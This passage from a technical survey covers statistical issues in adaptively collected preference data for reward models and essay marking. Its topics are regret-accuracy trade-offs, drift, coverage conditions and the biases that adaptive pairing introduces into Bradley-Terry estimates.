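None of these guarantees limits the error in the estimated strength of a poor option, because regret includes only the errors about policies that the algorithm chooses, as Feng and Fu's proof shows. If an option has posterior mean -2 and standard deviation 0.5, it beats the leader from the earlier calculation about once in 80 million draws. Its true strength could be -1 or -3, but learning which would almost never change what the rule shows next.

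Low regret also limits how accurate such estimates can be. In the running example, suppose the regret of a comparison is the combined shortfall in strength of the two options. Every comparison that includes E adds at least 3.5 to the regret, so a total regret of 100 allows at most 28 of them. Each comparison provides at most 0.25 units of information about E, so without a prior the standard error is at least about 0.38. If all 28 comparisons are with A, the pairing that adds the least regret, the standard error is about 1.1. When regret grows only as $\log T$, the number of times raters see E can grow no faster than $\log T$.

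The same conflict arises in clinical trials and online experiments that measure one treatment at a time. Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023), in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, show that minimising regret makes it harder to estimate the gaps between treatments, because the experiment observes some treatments too rarely. *Privacy Preserving Adaptive Experiment Design* (2024) proves that small regret inevitably means large errors in estimated treatment effects, and gives an algorithm with a setting that controls the trade-off. According to *Beyond ATE* (2025), once regret reaches a certain minimum, giving up more accuracy reduces it no further, so a good design should never go beyond that point.

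## What happens to options that are rarely shown

When raters rarely see an option, its estimate stays imprecise and can change even though nobody has judged the option again. If few comparisons include a particular kind of option, the model also has little basis for scoring anything of that kind.

### Imprecise estimates

In the running example, 100 comparisons of A with B give a standard error of 0.20 for the gap between them. Five comparisons of E with A give a standard error of 2.65, and five of E with D give 1.16. If the five comparisons of E with A produced an estimate equal to the true gap of 3.5, the 95% interval would run from -1.7 to 8.7, so the answers would not be enough to conclude that A is better.

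With so few answers, these figures are only rough guides. E loses all five comparisons with A 86% of the time, and all five with D 37% of the time. When E loses all five, its strength has no finite estimate without a prior. If the prior for E's strength has a standard deviation of 1.5 and the opponent's strength is known, five comparisons with A reduce the standard deviation to about 1.31, and five with D reduce it to about 0.92.

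When each option has its own strength parameter, comparisons among other options cannot make up for showing one option rarely. If raters have seen E only in five comparisons with D, the standard error of the estimated gap in strength between E and any other option is at least 1.16, even after a million comparisons among the other four.

Low-regret rules add answers about poor options very slowly. Wu and Liu's limit on how often double Thompson sampling picks A first and E second grows with $\log T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. If the rule reaches that limit and E appears in no other comparisons, the standard error falls as follows:

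| Rounds | Comparisons of E with A | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 2.07 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 1.46 |
| 1,000,000 | 25 | 1.19 |
| 100,000,000 | 33 | 1.03 |

The standard error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\log T}$, so halving it requires raising the number of rounds to the fourth power, from 10,000 to $10^{16}$. Spreading 10,000 comparisons evenly over the ten pairs would give a standard error of 0.07.

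Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, derives the typical exposure, rather than a limit, for options that a system measures one at a time. When the random draws are normal, the number of times it shows a weaker option approaches

$$n\approx\frac{2\sigma^2\log T}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise in each measurement and $\Delta$ is the option's gap to the best. The standard error of the option's mean is $\sigma/\sqrt n$, which works out at $\Delta/\sqrt{2\log T}$. It is therefore about 23% of the gap after 10,000 rounds and 19% after a million, whatever the noise. The rule measures each weak option just precisely enough to tell that it is not the best, so the estimates of the weakest options are the least precise.

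This rate depends on the distribution of the random draws. Han proves that with other distributions, the number of times a weak option is shown can grow arbitrarily slowly. A designer who replaces normal draws with ones that take extreme values less often could leave weak options with far fewer answers than the formula gives.

### How estimates drift

The simplest kind of drift happens when the model re-estimates an option's opponents. Suppose raters have compared E only with D, and E's estimate is 1.5 below D's. If later comparisons of C with D raise D's estimate by 0.5, E's estimate rises by 0.5 too. This usually improves E's estimate, because evidence about D is also evidence about E.

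Some drift in an option's score comes only from how the scores are normalized. If the five strengths must sum to zero, new answers that raise A by 0.5 relative to the others also lower each of the other four by 0.1. The gaps among those four stay the same, so gaps are better than single scores for tracking an option over time.

Reward models drift for another reason, which is that all replies share the same parameters. Take a reward that is a weighted sum of features. After one answer, a gradient step changes the reward of any reply $y$ by

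$$\eta\,(1-p)\,z^\top\phi(y),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $p$ is the probability the model gave to the rater's answer, $z$ is the winner's features minus the loser's, and $\phi(y)$ is the feature vector of $y$. Suppose two good replies differ only by one unit of length, and the rater picks the longer one. With $\eta=0.1$ and $p=0.5$, the weight on length rises by 0.05. A garbled reply four units long gains 0.2, although the rater has said nothing about garbled text.

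If the model is refitted to all past answers, old comparisons in which long garbled replies lost will counteract this, but they can't once training stops using them. Dwaracherla and colleagues use runs of up to 40,000 comparisons and train on a buffer of the latest 3,200, so each answer drops out after another 100 batches. If one comparison in 5,000 includes a given kind of reply, the buffer contains no example of it about 53% of the time. If an option's exposure followed the limit for E above, it would appear only 0.15 times on average in the last 3,200 of 40,000 comparisons.

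The penalty that ties each network to its starting weights doesn't make up for the lost answers, because Dwaracherla and colleagues weaken it as the total number of answers collected grows, including those that have left the buffer. This suggests that little keeps the estimate for a rarely shown kind of reply from drifting late in a run, although they did not measure this.

In their experiments, the language model underneath the reward model stays frozen, so at least the features don't change. Asghari and colleagues train the language model too, updating it after each batch of 64 answers. The 100 small networks that measure uncertainty take its output as input, so each batch can change both the predicted rewards and the disagreement between networks for replies unlike any in that batch.

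Finally, the raters may change. Like most such methods, Wu and Liu's assumes that preferences stay fixed over time. Suppose a new group of raters likes D more than the old group did. D's estimate rises, which raises E's too, even if the new raters would dislike E as much as the old ones did. The posterior for E does not widen, because the model treats answers from the old raters as evidence about the new ones.

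### Measurements of forgetting

The most direct measurements come from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of chosen and rejected replies without a separate reward model. A reply's implied reward is proportional to how much more probable the trained model makes it than a reference model does. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one objective and then on another, using stored preference datasets. They measured accuracy as the share of test pairs for which the trained model favoured the chosen reply more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no overall change.

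| First objective, then second | First objective after stage 1 | First objective after stage 2 | Second objective after stage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, then harmless (HH-RLHF) | 66.1% | 55.4% | 41.1% |
| Harmless, then helpful (HH-RLHF) | 67.0% | 61.4% | 38.1% |
| Verbosity, then coherence (HelpSteer2) | 86.1% | 80.1% | 51.2% |
| Coherence, then verbosity (HelpSteer2) | 66.0% | 57.0% | 45.3% |
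| Harmless, then helpful (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 95.6% | 95.9% | 51.4% |

In the first four rows, the second stage of training undid part of what the model had learned in the first. The last column isolates drift, since the model had not yet seen any comparisons for the second objective. Training on helpfulness alone lowered accuracy on harmlessness to 41.1% with the HH-RLHF data but raised it to 73.5% with the PKU-SafeRLHF data. Drift can therefore help or harm, depending on how the objectives are related in the data.

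Bhandari and colleagues also tested whether the two objectives pulled the parameters in opposite directions. The gradients were nearly perpendicular, so direct conflict was probably not the main cause. They suggest indirect parameter drift or a difference in strength between the two training signals as possible causes, but they measured only the small set of added parameters they trained.

There is less evidence about separate reward models. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that alternates between updating a language model and its reward model. It reports that the reward model became slightly worse when its updates used only comparisons between the language model's newer and older replies. Adding data from the reward model's original distribution prevented this. The decline was measured, but forgetting is only the paper's hypothesis about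 its cause.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested what happens when training leaves out old comparisons. In each of four rounds, they collected new comparisons from a simulated rater (a reward model with seven billion parameters), trained a fresh small reward model, and optimised a language model against it. Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked clearly better than training it on only the latest ones.

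But this also meant training on up to four times as much data. When Wolf and colleagues instead sampled from all rounds and kept the amount of data constant, the result was only slightly better than with the latest comparisons alone. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from more comparisons rather than from keeping old ones. Since each reward model started from the same initial weights, the experiment does not measure how a continuously trained model forgets.

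Dwaracherla and colleagues followed the estimate for a single pair of replies, chosen as an illustration, through a whole run. The pair belonged to a test prompt, so its estimate changed only because of answers about other prompts. The simulated rater preferred the first reply 57.5% of the time. Under double Thompson sampling, the predicted probability of that preference dropped below one half at some points but ended above it. Under Boltzmann exploration, a rule that favours replies with high predicted rewards and ignores uncertainty, it ended below one half.

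Asghari and colleagues report that in earlier forms of online training, performance collapsed after some number of batches. This collapse is weak evidence that reward models forget, because the researchers fixed it by adding a small positive constant to the signal that trains the language model, without changing how the reward model learns.

None of these experiments measured whether rarely shown replies drift more than frequently shown ones. The claim that they do is an inference from how the training works.

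### Replies the data do not cover

A reward model can fail on a kind of reply even without drift. Suppose a selection rule shows raters only fluent replies, which differ in usefulness but are never garbled. The raters' answers then determine the model's weight on usefulness, but its weight on garbling is still set by the prior or the random starting weights. The model could rank every fluent pair correctly and still give a garbled reply a high score.

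This matters little if the reward model only scores fluent replies. It becomes a problem when a policy (here, a language model in training) is optimised for the predicted reward and starts producing replies that the reward model scores wrongly. In the first round of Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the reward model was trained only on the starting model's replies. The simulated rater's average score fell below zero once the policy's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model passed about 200 nats. In later rounds, the comparisons included replies from the optimised models, and scores stayed positive.

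Random sampling can also leave some kinds of reply poorly covered. Wolf and colleagues cite earlier findings that reward models are poorly calibrated for high-scoring replies because ordinary sampling rarely produces them. Thompson sampling covers these replies better but may miss bad ones.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal coverage condition for learning from a fixed dataset. Let $r^*$ be the true reward and $r$ a candidate reward model. The candidate's error about the gap between two replies is

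$$e_r(y,y')=\big[r^*(y)-r^*(y')\big]-\big[r(y)-r(y')\big].$$

For a target policy $\pi$ and a reference distribution of replies $\mu$, the coverage coefficient is

$$C=\max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r}\frac{\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\mu}\,[e_r(y,y')]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\,[e_r(y,y')^2]}}\right\}.$$

The denominator is the candidate's typical error on the pairs in the dataset. The numerator is how much the candidate underestimates the target policy's average advantage over the reference. $C$ must be finite. This condition fails if some candidate is almost exactly right about every pair in the data but badly wrong about the target policy.

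For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, a simpler coefficient gives an upper limit on $C$ when both use the same data:

$$C_{\text{lin}}=\sqrt{d^\top\Sigma^{-1}d},$$

where $d$ is the average difference in features between the target policy's replies and the reference's, and $\Sigma$ is the average of $zz^\top$ over the compared pairs. Suppose the compared replies have a mean squared difference of 1 in usefulness and 0.01 in garbling, and the two differences are uncorrelated. For a target policy that differs from the reference by one unit of usefulness, $C_{\text{lin}}$ is 1. If it differs by one unit of garbling, $C_{\text{lin}}$ is 10, and if the compared pairs never differ in garbling, it is infinite.

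*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that uncertainty depends on the difference between two replies' features, not on either reply alone. If raters saw garbled replies thousands of times, but always paired with equally garbled ones, the data would still not show how much garbling matters.

Zhan and colleagues prove that with $N$ comparisons, their method falls short of the target policy by at most about

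$$C\,\kappa\sqrt{\frac{\log\mathcal N}{N}},$$

up to a constant. Here $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the class of reward models, and $\kappa$ is one over the smallest slope of the choice curve. In the Bradley-Terry model with rewards between 0 and 3.5, $\kappa$ is about 35, for the same reason that comparing A with E is so uninformative. The number of comparisons needed grows with $C^2$, so by the linear measure the garbling example could need 100 times as many as the usefulness example.

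This guarantee holds because the method keeps every reward model that fits the raters' answers nearly as well as the best one, and picks the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the reference across those models. If one model wrongly gave garbled text a high score, the method would not favour a policy that produces it, because other models that fit the data would give such text a low score. Ordinary optimisation uses a single reward model, so it lacks this protection.

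Zhan and colleagues also prove that every method depends on coverage in the worst case. They measure coverage by the largest ratio between how often the target policy produces a reply and how often that reply appears in the data. If a reply makes up 10% of the target's output but only 0.1% of the data, the ratio is 100. These results assume independently drawn pairs, which an adaptive design does not provide.

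How much coverage a system needs depends on how it is trained. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that offline methods such as DPO need global coverage to reach the best policy. Weaker, local coverage is enough for reinforcement learning that generates new replies during training. Even then, the reward model can go out of date as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the starting model's replies gives inconsistent estimates for the updated model, so even unlimited data from the starting model would not remove the error.

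### When neglect is harmless

If only the best option matters, ignoring the others can be sensible. In the table above, E has a posterior mean of -2 and a standard deviation of 1.19 after a million rounds. If A's strength is known to be 1.5 and E's posterior is normal and correct, E has about a 0.16% chance of being better than A. Never choosing E loses an expected 0.0006 units of strength, so more comparisons of E would be a waste.

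Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) extend this argument to language models in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. In the version of DPO they study, each round draws replies from the current model, collects answers and updates the model using only those answers. As the model approaches the target policy, its replies cover the target's replies better, so the next round is more informative. The number of comparisons needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for a learner limited to the starting model's replies. For an error of 0.01, these factors are about 5 and 10,000.

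This process still converges even though it discards old answers and neglects replies that the improving model no longer writes. The proof requires large enough batches, Bradley-Terry raters with fixed preferences, and a fixed target policy whose own replies vary in every feature. When these conditions fail, neglecting those replies becomes harmful.

Poor estimates of rarely shown options can become a problem when the goal changes. Suppose a developer has compared D and E only with A, five times each, and later needs to know which of the two is worse. Under the normal approximation, the estimates put them in the wrong order 31% of the time. Five direct comparisons of D with E would reduce this to 10%. A school that first wanted to pick a prize-winning essay and later decided to mark all of them would face the same problem.

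New users can have a similar effect, because an option that earlier raters disliked may suit them. *PEARL* (2026) simulates users whose preferences partly flip. At a flip rate of 0.5, a model that stopped learning averaged a reward of 0.541 after ten passes through the data, no better than random choice at 0.542. A greedy rule that kept learning reached 0.601, and the paper's own method reached 0.641. These figures show how much reward a model can lose by not learning from new users, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of neglecting options.

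Developers also reuse data. They may later train a reward model for reinforcement learning on comparisons that Thompson sampling collected to find the best of 100 replies. It will have to score replies that weren't worth showing when the goal was to find the best one. In Asghari and colleagues' training, for example, errors in the scores of bad replies affect the language model directly.

Even if the goal, the users and the use of the data stay the same, the argument holds only if the posterior is wide enough for a good option to be shown again after a few unlucky answers. If the posterior is too narrow, guaranteeing every option a minimum exposure limits the damage, as a later section explains.

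A poor choice of opponents can also leave the best option unidentified. In the example from Li and Yan described earlier, raters compare two weaker replies while the best one goes unseen. Always comparing new replies with those of a fixed reference model may not help. In a second example, the reference model nearly always writes a bad reply, while two good replies differ by 2 in reward. Both beat the bad reply almost every time, so raters' choices hardly show which good reply is better. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 1/64, the policy then stays below the best for an exponentially long time, although the guaranteed shortfall is only 0.01.

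All these calculations assume that a rarely shown option's estimate is imprecise but correct on average. When earlier answers determine which options raters see again, the estimate can also be systematically too low or too high.

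## Bias that arises when earlier answers choose later comparisons

Suppose raters compare an option with a fixed reference, and its true chance of winning is one half. The system drops the option if it loses its first two comparisons, and otherwise collects eight more. With probability 1/4 the option loses both, and its observed win rate stays at zero. In the other cases it wins 1.33 of the first two on average and 4 of the next eight, or 5.33 out of ten. Its average observed win rate is therefore

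$$0.25\times 0+0.75\times 0.533=0.40.$$

The average estimated win rate is 0.10 too low, even though the raters were impartial in every comparison. The system collects eight more answers only after a lucky start, and these pull the win rate down towards 0.5. After an unlucky start, eight more answers would have pulled it up towards 0.5, but the system doesn't collect them.

The bias comes from giving a record of two comparisons the same weight as a record of ten. Pooling the records of a thousand such options would give about 4,000 wins in 8,000 comparisons, which is the right proportion. But pooling doesn't help someone who needs an estimate for each option.

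### Why averages come out too low

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that this happens under a broad class of selection rules. They study options that a system measures one at a time, such as treatments in a clinical trial, and estimate each option's true mean by the average of its results. The dropped option fits this setting because its opponent never changes. The proof needs two conditions:

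- Exploit. If the rule would pick an option when its average so far is low, it would also pick that option if the average were higher and everything else were the same.
- Independence of irrelevant options. When the rule passes over an option, that option's results have no influence on which of the others it picks. (This is a condition on the selection rule, unlike the similarly named assumption about raters in the multinomial logit model.)

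Under these conditions, the expected average of every option, including the best, is at or below its true mean at a fixed time. The two are equal only if the number of times the rule picks the option does not depend on its results. The conditions hold for greedy selection, for rules based on upper confidence bounds, and for common forms of Thompson sampling. With only two options, the first condition is enough.

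In one simulation, Nie and colleagues ran Thompson sampling 10,000 times on five options, with true means from 0.25 to 1.0 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. After 100 rounds, at least three of the five sample averages were below their true means in 67% of the runs. With a fixed schedule, this would happen in half the runs. A greedy rule still had a bias of about -0.2 after 1,000 rounds, because it never returned to options whose early results were poor.

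They test two main corrections. The simpler one is data splitting. Each time the rule picks an option, the system collects two results, uses one to update the rule and keeps the other for the estimate. The results it keeps are unbiased, but the estimate uses only half the data. In the short runs, of 8 to 80 rounds, the mean squared error rose by 1% to 35%.

The other correction is a conditional maximum likelihood estimate. It looks for the true means under which the results are most probable, given that the rule made exactly the picks it did. If $h_{\mu_k}$ is the distribution of results for option $k$ and $x_{km}$ is its $m$-th result, the conditional likelihood is

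$$\frac{1}{Z(\mu)}\prod_{k}\prod_{m}h_{\mu_k}(x_{km})\prod_t \Pr(\text{pick}_{t+1}\mid\text{results up to }t).$$

The correction comes from $Z(\mu)$, the probability of that sequence of picks if the true means are $\mu$. When the rule has stopped selecting an option, we would expect to see a poor start whatever the option's true mean, so the poor start is weaker evidence that its true mean is low.

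For Thompson sampling, this method removed 63% to 81% of the bias and reduced the mean squared error by 10% to 38%. For the three other rules in the short runs, it removed at least 82% of the bias. But the analyst has to know the selection rule exactly, and the system has to add random noise to every pick so that the likelihood is smooth enough to maximise. So the method cannot correct existing data collected without that noise. The next section covers another remedy, weighting answers by their selection probabilities.

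### When the bias changes sign

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) argue in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* that the title of Nie and colleagues' paper could mislead practitioners. Nie and colleagues' theorem applies to an option and a stopping time that the analyst fixed in advance, but people usually stop when the results look clear and then report the winner. Picking options for further measurement because their results are high biases their averages downwards, while stopping early or reporting an option for the same reason biases them upwards.

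For any fixed option, the bias depends on how its average $\hat\mu$ varies with the number of times $N$ the system measures it:

$$\text{bias}=-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\mu,N)}{\mathbb E[N]}.$$

For the dropped option, the expected number of comparisons is 8 and the covariance is 0.8, which gives -0.10 as before. The covariance is positive because the option gets more comparisons when its results are good. If the system instead stops as soon as the option wins once, good results lead to fewer comparisons and the covariance is negative. An option that truly wins half the time then has an average observed win rate of 0.69. Reporting only the winner also biases the estimate upward. If a system measures ten equally good options once each, with a noise standard deviation of 1, the highest result is on average 1.54 above the true value.

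A search for the best option involves all three kinds of choice, so the net bias is hard to guess. Shin and colleagues show that for lil' UCB, a search rule based on upper confidence bounds, the average of the option reported as best is always too high in expectation.

The direction of the bias also depends on which outcomes the analyst looks at. Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020), in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, study sequential halving, which measures all the remaining options equally often and discards the weaker half after each round. Each option's average is too low over all runs, but it is too high in the runs where the option wins and too low in the runs where it loses. The option that the system may drop follows the same pattern, with an average win rate of 0.533 when the system keeps it and zero when it doesn't.

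Knowing only the overall bias can therefore mislead an analyst. Shin and colleagues give the example of a company that tests prototypes of an online service and stops each test early if the prototype's revenue looks good enough. The estimates are too high overall, but the estimates for the rejected prototypes are too low. A company that knew only about the overall bias might wrongly conclude that the rejected prototypes are even worse than they looked.

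These theorems are about averages, and Bradley-Terry strengths are not averages. Only the gaps between strengths matter, so an equal error in every strength would do no harm. But a rule such as Thompson sampling stops choosing weak options far more often than it stops choosing the leader, so the weak options' strengths should be underestimated more, and the leader's advantage should look too large.

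### Matching options of similar strength

Adaptive schemes for marking essays usually pair essays that seem about equally good, because close comparisons are informative. The resulting bias stretches the scale, making estimates too high for strong essays and too low for weak ones, rather than too low for every essay.

This bias can appear with as few as four equally good essays. In the first round, two of them win by luck. A Swiss tournament then pairs essays with the same number of wins, so one essay must finish with two wins and another with two losses. If the winners met the losers instead, the luck would often even out, and a quarter of the time every essay would finish with one win and one loss. With a mild penalty to keep the estimates finite (the α-adjustment described below), the average squared error is 1.8 under Swiss pairing and 1.2 when winners meet losers.

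*Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) describes the same process among strong essays. When two are compared, one has to win, and the model then rates it very highly for having beaten a strong opponent. Further comparisons of the two would correct this, but most assessments collect too few.

They measured the effect with simulated answers from a Bradley-Terry model. Each assessment had 100 items, whose strengths had a standard deviation of 2. Each item was compared once in each of 20 rounds, making 1,000 comparisons in total. The strengths followed a normal, two-peaked or skewed distribution, and the pairing was either random or Swiss. They simulated 1,000 assessments for each of the six combinations and fitted each assessment with four different penalties.

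All four penalties kept the bias small under random pairing, but under Swiss pairing they all left strong items too high and weak items too low. The α-adjustment had clearly the smallest errors and was the only one that kept the overall spread of the estimates close to the true value of 2.

### A reanalysis of exam essays

Swiss pairing is cruder than the adaptive schemes that assessment companies use, and simulated judges may not behave like real ones. Hamilton and Tawn therefore reanalysed data from Bramley and Vitello's 2019 study of 150 English essays from the GCSE, an exam that pupils in England take at about 16. Eighteen examiners compared the essays under an adaptive scheme, with about 14 judgements per essay. Sixteen other examiners compared the same essays in random pairs, with about 13 per essay. Examiners from the first group also compared nearly every possible pair among 20 of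 the essays.

Without a penalty, the strengths had a standard deviation of 4.60 in the adaptive data and 1.52 in all the data combined. An essay one standard deviation better than another would win 99% of comparisons between them under the first estimate and 82% under the second. The two groups of examiners may also have differed in how consistently they judged, which would affect the spread but is unlikely to triple it, especially as the combined data include the adaptive judgements.

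The stretched scale also inflated scale separation reliability, the usual measure of quality and the one that Jayasinghe and colleagues' KG-SSR rule tries to increase. This reliability is one minus the ratio of the average error variance to the variance of the estimated strengths. If the average error variance were 1, a spread of 1.52 would give a reliability of 0.57, while a spread of 4.60 would give 0.95. Standard errors grow as estimates become more extreme, but in the real data they did not grow enough to offset the wider spread. Bramley and Vitello found a higher reliability for the adaptive data alone than for the combined data, even though the combined data had about twice as many judgements per essay.

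Assessors use this statistic to decide how many comparisons to collect, so they may stop too soon if it is inflated. The inflation also makes adaptive schemes look better than random ones in trials that compare the two. Hamilton and Tawn report that, because of such concerns, the assessment platform Digital Assess made its pairing less adaptive, and No More Marking, the largest platform, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme.

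### Four penalties and a bootstrap

Maximum likelihood chooses strengths so that each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Each of the four penalties adds a small quantity to the actual number, negative for strong options and positive for weak ones. In the table, $w_r/m_r$ is the observed win rate of option $r$, $\bar p_r$ is its predicted chance of winning, averaged over all possible opponents, and $p_{r0}$ is its predicted chance of beating an imaginary option of average strength. The last three columns give the standard deviation of the estimated strengths of the 150 essays.

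| Method | Quantity added to the wins | Adaptive data | Random data | Combined data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | None | 4.60 | No finite estimate | 1.52 |
| Firth's method | Derived from the information matrix | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| ε-adjustment | $0.3\,(1-2w_r/m_r)$ | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Dummy option | $0.25\,(1-2p_{r0})$ | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| α-adjustment, α = 0.3 | $0.3\,(1-2\bar p_r)$ | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
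| α-adjustment, α = 0.5 | $0.5\,(1-2\bar p_r)$ | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

The choice of penalty makes little difference in the combined data. With the ε-adjustment, which No More Marking's software uses, the estimated spread is more than twice as large in the adaptive data as in the combined data.

The ε-adjustment fails because it depends on the observed win rate. Suppose a strong essay would beat 90% of a typical set of opponents but wins only 60% of its comparisons because the selection scheme keeps pairing it with strong ones. With a constant of 0.3, the ε-adjustment subtracts only 0.06 wins, while the α-adjustment subtracts 0.24 because it uses the essay's predicted chance of winning against all opponents. Firth's method has a different problem, since its usual form assumes that the answers did not influence which pairs were compared.

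Hamilton and Tawn also offer a more theoretical reason why the α-adjustment works. The adjustment multiplies the likelihood by a power of $p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$ for every pair, and this quantity is largest for the close pairs that an adaptive scheme tends to select. The penalty therefore acts roughly like the probability that the scheme would have chosen the observed pairs. This argument is a heuristic, because the exact likelihood has no selection term that depends on the strengths.

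No single value of α worked everywhere. The adaptive essay data seemed to need 0.5, which shrank the random data too much. Their other proposal is therefore a bootstrap, which estimates the bias by simulating the whole assessment again:

1. Fit the strengths to the real answers, with any of the penalties.
2. Treat these estimates as the truth and simulate a new assessment. Keep the real first-round pairs, which did not depend on any answers, and let the adaptive rule choose the later pairs from the simulated answers.
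3. Fit the strengths to the simulated answers, using the same penalty.
4. Repeat the second and third steps 40 times. For each option, the average simulated estimate minus the original estimate is the estimated bias.
5. Subtract this bias from the original estimate.

For example, if an essay's original estimate is 3.0 and its simulated estimates average 3.6, the procedure has apparently added 0.6, so the corrected estimate is 2.4.

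In another 100 simulated assessments for each combination, the bootstrap reduced the bias to nearly zero, whichever penalty was used for the starting estimates. It also made the typical error much smaller under Swiss pairing, but helped little under random pairing. The spread of the simulated estimates can be used to calculate confidence intervals.

So far, the evidence that the bootstrap works comes only from simulated raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The bootstrap also needs a complete description of the selection rule, so Hamilton and Tawn could not apply it to the 150 essays, where the details of the adaptive algorithm were unavailable. For such cases they tentatively recommend the α-adjustment with α = 0.5.

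### Why the selection rule drops out of the likelihood

Many statisticians would say that none of this should matter to a Bayesian analysis. Let $S_t$ be the option set in question $t$, $y_t$ the answer, and $q_t$ the probability that the selection rule picks $S_t$ given everything that came before. The probability of the whole record, for strengths $s$, is

$$\prod_{t} q_t(S_t\mid\text{earlier sets and answers})\;P(y_t\mid S_t,s).$$

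The rule depends only on earlier questions and answers, which are part of the record, so every $q_t$ is the same number whatever the true strengths are. These factors multiply the likelihood by a constant, which changes neither its maximum nor the posterior. Two analysts with identical questions and answers should therefore reach identical estimates, even if an adaptive rule chose the pairs for one and the other took them from a random list.

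*Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts* (Danaf, Guevara and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument for surveys and recommender systems. The argument covers rules with a random element, including Thompson sampling, because draws from the posterior depend on the strengths only through the answers. It would fail if someone chose pairs using knowledge that is not in the record, such as a teacher's knowledge of which pupils write well.

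Suppose a system drops any option that loses its first two comparisons, and the prior for each option's win rate is uniform between 0 and 1. After two losses, the posterior mean is 0.25. If the system compares a large number of options whose true win rates really are uniform, the true win rates of the dropped options also average 0.25, so the posterior mean needs no correction for the dropping.

Among options whose true win rate is 0.5, a quarter get an estimate of 0.25, and the rest get 0.528 on average. The overall average is 0.458, but it would have been 0.5 if every option had received ten comparisons. So the Bayesian estimate is biased for options with a given true strength, even though it is right on average over all the options with a given record. Both can hold because most options that lose their first two comparisons have true win rates below 0.5.

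A developer who knows roughly how strengths are distributed and wants the best estimate for each record can rely on the first kind of average. Hamilton and Tawn measured the second kind by fixing the strengths and simulating the assessment 1,000 times. They also give the same likelihood argument. An adaptive scheme does not change the estimate for a given set of answers, but it makes sets of answers that produce extreme estimates more common.

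The Bayesian guarantee also depends on a sensible prior, and plain maximum likelihood uses no prior. The likelihood argument implies only that the same answers to the same pairs would have given the spread of 4.60 under any schedule.

### The dispute in market research

Market researchers argued over the same question in the 2000s about conjoint analysis, which estimates how much buyers value each feature of a product by asking them to compare products. In a widely used adaptive version, respondents said how strongly they preferred one of two products, and the software chose pairs that seemed nearly equal in value to that respondent.

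In *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, Hauser and Toubia (2005) simulated 1,000 respondents with identical tastes, who each answered 20 such questions. The ten features had true values from 10 to 100. The estimates were too high for every feature, by 18% for the least valuable and 12% for the most valuable.

They attribute this to a winner's curse. When the software searches many possible pairs for the one with the smallest estimated gap, it tends to pick one whose gap it has underestimated. The answer then shows a larger gap than predicted, and the estimates tend to move upwards. To test this, they kept the adaptively chosen questions but replaced the random errors in the answers with new ones. The bias disappeared, which shows that it came from the link between the questions and earlier errors.

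Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007) replied in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* that an analyst who follows the likelihood principle can ignore the selection rule once the data are collected. The likelihood principle holds that all the information in the data about a model's parameters is in the likelihood. An estimate can satisfy this principle and still be biased in repeated simulations, as the posterior mean for the dropped option is.

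The disagreement was also partly about which data to include. The software chose its first pairs using respondents' initial ratings of each feature. Danaf and colleagues point out that Hauser and Toubia left these ratings out of their estimates, so the likelihood argument does not hold.

The finding may not fully apply to questions that ask only which option is better. Hauser and Toubia tested one adaptive method for such questions and found no more relative bias than with a fixed design. But that method narrows the range of plausible feature values rather than simply matching options by strength. The results for Swiss pairing show that matching can distort estimates from these questions too.

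### Missing answers and wrong models

The probability $q_t$ is a constant only if the answers it depends on are in the analysis. Suppose half of all options truly win 70% of the time and the other half 30%, and the system again drops any option that loses its first two comparisons. It keeps 91% of the strong options and 51% of the weak ones. An analyst who treats the first two answers as screening and uses only the later eight will estimate the average win rate of all options at 0.56, when it is actually 0.50. Including the first two answers, along with the options dropped after them, removes the error.

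Danaf and colleagues prove that estimates converge on the truth if the first questions do not depend on the respondent's preferences and the analysis includes every answer that influenced a later question. If the analysis leaves out some of those answers, the estimates can stay wrong however many respondents take part, although in simulations the bias shrank as each person answered more questions. Dwaracherla and colleagues train their reward models only on recent answers, although older ones helped to choose the pairs. This allows estimates to drift. It also breaks the second condition, and how much bias that adds is an open question.

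The likelihood argument also assumes that the model of the raters is correct. Suppose raters answer at random 10% of the time and the analyst fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. In the running example, the true gap between A and E is 3.5. With unlimited direct comparisons of A with E, the estimated gap would be 2.49. With unlimited comparisons of neighbours (A with B, B with C, C with D, D with E), it would be 3.08. Random answers shrink the estimated gap most for lopsided pairs. So although the selection rule still drops out of the formula, the wrong values that the estimates converge to depend on which pairs it selects.

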